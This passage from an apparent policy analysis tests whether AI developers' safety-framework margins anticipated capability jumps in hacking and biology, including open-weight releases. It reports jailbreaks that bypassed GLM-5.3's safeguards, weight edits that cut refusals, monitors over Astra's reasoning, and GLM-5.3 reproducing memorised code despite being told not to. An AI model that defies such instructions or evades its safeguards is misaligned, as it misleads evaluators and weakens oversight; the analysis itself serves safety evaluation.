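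Effective compute is also hardest to estimate for the methods that now produce much of the progress. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was finished. A developer that counted only the computation spent on base models would have recorded no increase. Anthropic's definition would in principle capture such gains because it measures effective compute by performance, but someone would have to test the model's performance before knowing whether the full capability tests were due. Letting a finished model reason for longer can also improve its results without further training.

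The compute margins therefore cannot be tested properly. Only Anthropic's has a stated size, 6x, and on the central estimate it would have been too small to absorb the jump in hacking.

### Score margins

A warning line works if the first model to cross it is still below the capability threshold. The table compares the last result below each line with the next model's result. Google and OpenAI have not published the values of their warning lines for hacking, so those rows use the developers' own findings about where the models stood.

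| Line | Last result below it | Next model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's alert threshold for hacking | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0 of 12 hard challenges | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 6 of 12, alert reached | Held |
| OpenAI's warning levels for hacking | GPT-5.2-Codex: 87% on CVE-Bench, 8 of 15 range scenarios | GPT-5.3-Codex: 90% and 12 of 15, levels reached | Failed |
| OpenAI's line for predicting the effects of protein mutations, 0.60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.30 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.40 | Held so far |
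| Anthropic's line for uplift in weapons planning, 2.8 times | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 2.1 times | Claude Opus 4: 2.53 times | Cannot be tested |

Google's line gave more than one release of warning, but that conclusion depends on Google's own account and on a framework that changed during that time.

OpenAI's warning levels gave no advance notice of High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them on all three tests, and also the first for which OpenAI could not rule out High capability. Its gains over GPT-5.2-Codex were small and uncertain, so they do not explain this well. The warning levels were probably too close to High. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for the High rating, so it may never have intended the levels to give warning a full release ahead, in which case they were not a margin.

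The biological line held because the scores barely moved. Anthropic's trial was too small to show which side of the line Opus 4 was on. The gap between that line and the fivefold uplift that Anthropic considered a significant risk is useful only if a trial can show where in the gap a model falls.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement, and its next Astra model reached High 75 days later. OpenAI had published an indicative threshold for High on some of its tests but no separate, earlier warning level, so there was no margin to absorb the jump.

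### Time margins

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and later versions allowed six. A three-month rule would have required one test between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about two weeks before the newer model's release. It would have required none between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, or between Sol and Astra, since both gaps were about two months. A six-month rule would not have required a test in any of the three gaps.

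OpenAI's path from High to a possible Critical rating is a harder test of the six-month rule. OpenAI released its first model rated High in hacking on February 5, 2026. Six months later, on August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A developer that tested only on those two dates would have had no results between the High rating and the possible Critical one.

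These rules allow for average progress. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. The step to Mythos Preview was equal to an estimated nine months of progress, which is a 3.8-fold increase at the same rate.

Both calendar rules therefore failed as margins. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested their new flagship models before release. But a calendar rule matters most for models that are still in training or used only inside a company, and the public has the least information about those models.

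### Precaution

Since June 2025 in biology and December 2025 in hacking, OpenAI has been preparing for the possibility that an upcoming model will reach High. Such a plan succeeds if the safeguards are in place before a model shows the capability. OpenAI met this condition in biology, where its High safeguards date from July 2025 and the rating was still precautionary more than a year later.

In hacking, OpenAI had safeguards ready for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of its release, eight weeks after announcing the plan, though the six universal jailbreaks showed that they were imperfect. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex without the High rating. If those models were as similar to GPT-5.3-Codex as Irregular found, people had been using models about as close to High for up to two months without the full safeguards. OpenAI's own tests showed a larger difference between the models,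 and on that evidence the precaution for High worked.

Release and internal use have to be judged separately for the Critical level. According to the evidence OpenAI published, Astra's access limits and refusal training were in place when customers received the model.

The stronger safeguards came too late for Astra's internal use. OpenAI holds that a Critical model needs them during development as well as before release, because a misaligned model could cause harm without any malicious user. But Astra already existed when OpenAI concluded that it might be Critical. OpenAI then paused internal work that had been going on without the safeguards it now considered necessary. No attack by Astra is known to have followed.

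The Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra took no part, shows the same weakness. OpenAI later tested its safeguards against the incident and believes that the ones it already used for released products would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI's customers were using models with better safeguards than its own evaluators were. For Astra, OpenAI has since deployed monitors, based on those it uses internally, that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity.

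Anthropic had no hacking threshold and restricted Mythos Preview on judgement alone. Outsiders therefore had no rule they could use to predict the decision or hold the company to it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that serves a model from its own computers can later add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and change it. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover everything users later do to improve it or remove its safeguards.

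Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made its Kimi K3 model available on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) appeared on July 23, so the institutes had results before the planned release of the weights, which could not be undone. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

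| Test | GLM-5.2, June | Kimi K3, July | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not stated |
| ExploitBench, full control out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 2% to 40%. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. The assessment compared Kimi K3 with other models but did not use a capability threshold or a warning line, so there is no way to test whether the model had an adequate margin.

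GLM-5.3 followed on August 14, 59 days after GLM-5.2. Z.ai had let it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments during training, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The company warned that because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, only selected security partners would have access during two weeks of testing and strengthening before the weights were released.

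Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared the published model with Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so their warning also serves Anthropic's interests. Even so, the two models' results on ExploitBench were close. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that chance could easily explain.

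A month earlier, Kimi K3 had not reached full control on any of the 41 flaws. If its true success rate had been 12%, the same as GLM-5.3's, the chance of no success in 41 single attempts would have been at most about one in 200. The best open-weight model in August was therefore almost certainly better at this task than the best one in July, unless differences between the testers' set-ups explain the gap. On another of Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. Two equally good models would differ by this much about 12% of the time.

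CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model. On ExploitBench, at least, Anthropic took 61 days to get from that level to Mythos Preview's, and Z.ai took 59.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading ones depend on the tests used. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag two or three months longer, using Epoch AI's combined hacking index. The gap may be wider still on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, while Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

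GLM-5.3's results in finding vulnerabilities are also less reliable than they look. In Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined on flaws planted in open-source software. Sometimes the memorised code gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. When Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular has seen closed models draw on memorised code too.

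The two-week delay failed as a safety margin because it did little to limit misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They also altered the weights so that the model refused less but kept most of its ordinary ability, according to Kumari. A developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

The remaining margin, the lag between the strongest closed models and open-weight ones, gives time to defenders rather than to the developer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that AISI sees this lag as a period in which people with access to the strongest closed models can repair software before similar abilities become freely available. Participants in Project Glasswing used their access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But they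 had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and after a flaw is found, the fix still has to reach users' computers. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users.

### Whether a higher score means a higher risk

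These verdicts all assume that a jump in a score matters. Someone could accept every number and still object that no margin failed in an important way, because the tests measure ability under artificial conditions. AISI's ranges have no security teams, Astra barely improved at avoiding detection, and novices with AI help did no better than novices without it at completing a sequence of laboratory tasks.

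The expected-harm model of Anterola and colleagues makes the objection precise. They multiply the number of attacks in a year N by the chance of success P and the harm per success h, then scale the harm that AI enables by an exposure factor s for the way the developer released the model:

expected harm = s × N × P × h

For a model that anyone can use through a public service, s is 1. It is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights. A jump on a benchmark mainly affects P, and by less than the odds ratio suggests. On SRE-Bench, the odds of success rose 59-fold from Sol to Astra, but the success rate rose only from 69% to 99%, a factor of 1.4. The two measures are closer when the starting success rate is low. Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6, and its odds of success were 12 times as high.

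A developer can also offset a jump by restricting access. If P rises tenfold and the restrictions cut s to a tenth, expected harm does not change. With open weights and an s of 2, the same rise would multiply expected harm by 20. These values are invented, and Anterola and colleagues also call theirs illustrative. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

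The objection is right about biology, where a rise in written scores is weak evidence of what a novice could make. It also means that no odds ratio can be read as a multiple of danger. But it doesn't show that OpenAI's margins would have absorbed the jumps, because OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels for hacking by what a model can do, whether or not anyone is likely to suffer harm. Google's threshold does refer to expected harm, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level and remain below Google's threshold.

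Some of the evidence on hacking now comes from real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and its experts watched Astra compromise the public version of a widely used browser. Risk can also grow while a model's scores stay the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that new tools or new methods of attack may call for stronger safeguards even if the model has not changed, and publishing a model's weights raises s immediately. A margin is meant to give developers time to deal with such uncertainty, and they lose that time if they wait until a jump in scores has become a measurable jump in harm.

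### The margin that the largest jump required

The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is the largest of those that have been estimated in months of ordinary progress. It was equivalent to an 8x to 13x increase in effective compute. Anthropic's first policy set a margin of 6x, which included a factor of 1.5 for measurement error and later improvements in elicitation. With the same allowance, the margin would have had to be 11x to 19x to absorb this jump, two to three times what Anthropic chose.

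Testing more often could have replaced a wider margin. At the pace of those 61 days, effective compute would have grown 4x in 33 to 42 days. To keep its 6x margin, Anthropic would have had to test every five or six weeks, including at least once between the two releases, on an unfinished model. This assumes the ability grew steadily. If most of it appeared within a few days of training, even tests on that schedule could have missed it.

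A margin expressed in scores has to be very wide. If a developer sets its threshold at a 50% success rate, a warning line that allows for a 70-fold rise in the odds of success, the largest in the table, has to be at about 1.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model is below that line takes about 210 attempts without a success. For the 8.6-fold rise between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the line could be at about 10%, and 28 attempts without a success would be enough.

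Anthropic's Firefox test has enough attempts, at 250, to support the stricter line. Opus 4.6 scored 7.6% and would have crossed that line if the test had existed when Anthropic released the model. A cyber range that allows ten attempts per model has too few to support either line.

Weak elicitation can take up as much of a margin as a new model does. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Lyptus measured hacking time horizons on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the extra tokens lengthened the horizon as much as ten months of progress would.

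A developer that tested at the smaller budget would therefore have needed to allow for about 19 months of progress, nine for the jump and ten for the budget. That is a margin of roughly 70x to 220x in effective compute. The sum is rough, because the two estimates come from different tests and AI developers often use larger budgets than two million tokens.

If a developer had set its warning line 19 months of progress below Mythos Preview's level, Epoch AI's trend would have reached that line in April 2025. OpenAI released o3 that month, and the model could not complete any of OpenAI's range scenarios. The developer would still have had to start preparing for a model like Mythos Preview then, and to treat every later flagship as possibly dangerous. OpenAI adopted a similar policy eight months after o3, when it decided to treat later models as possibly having High capability.
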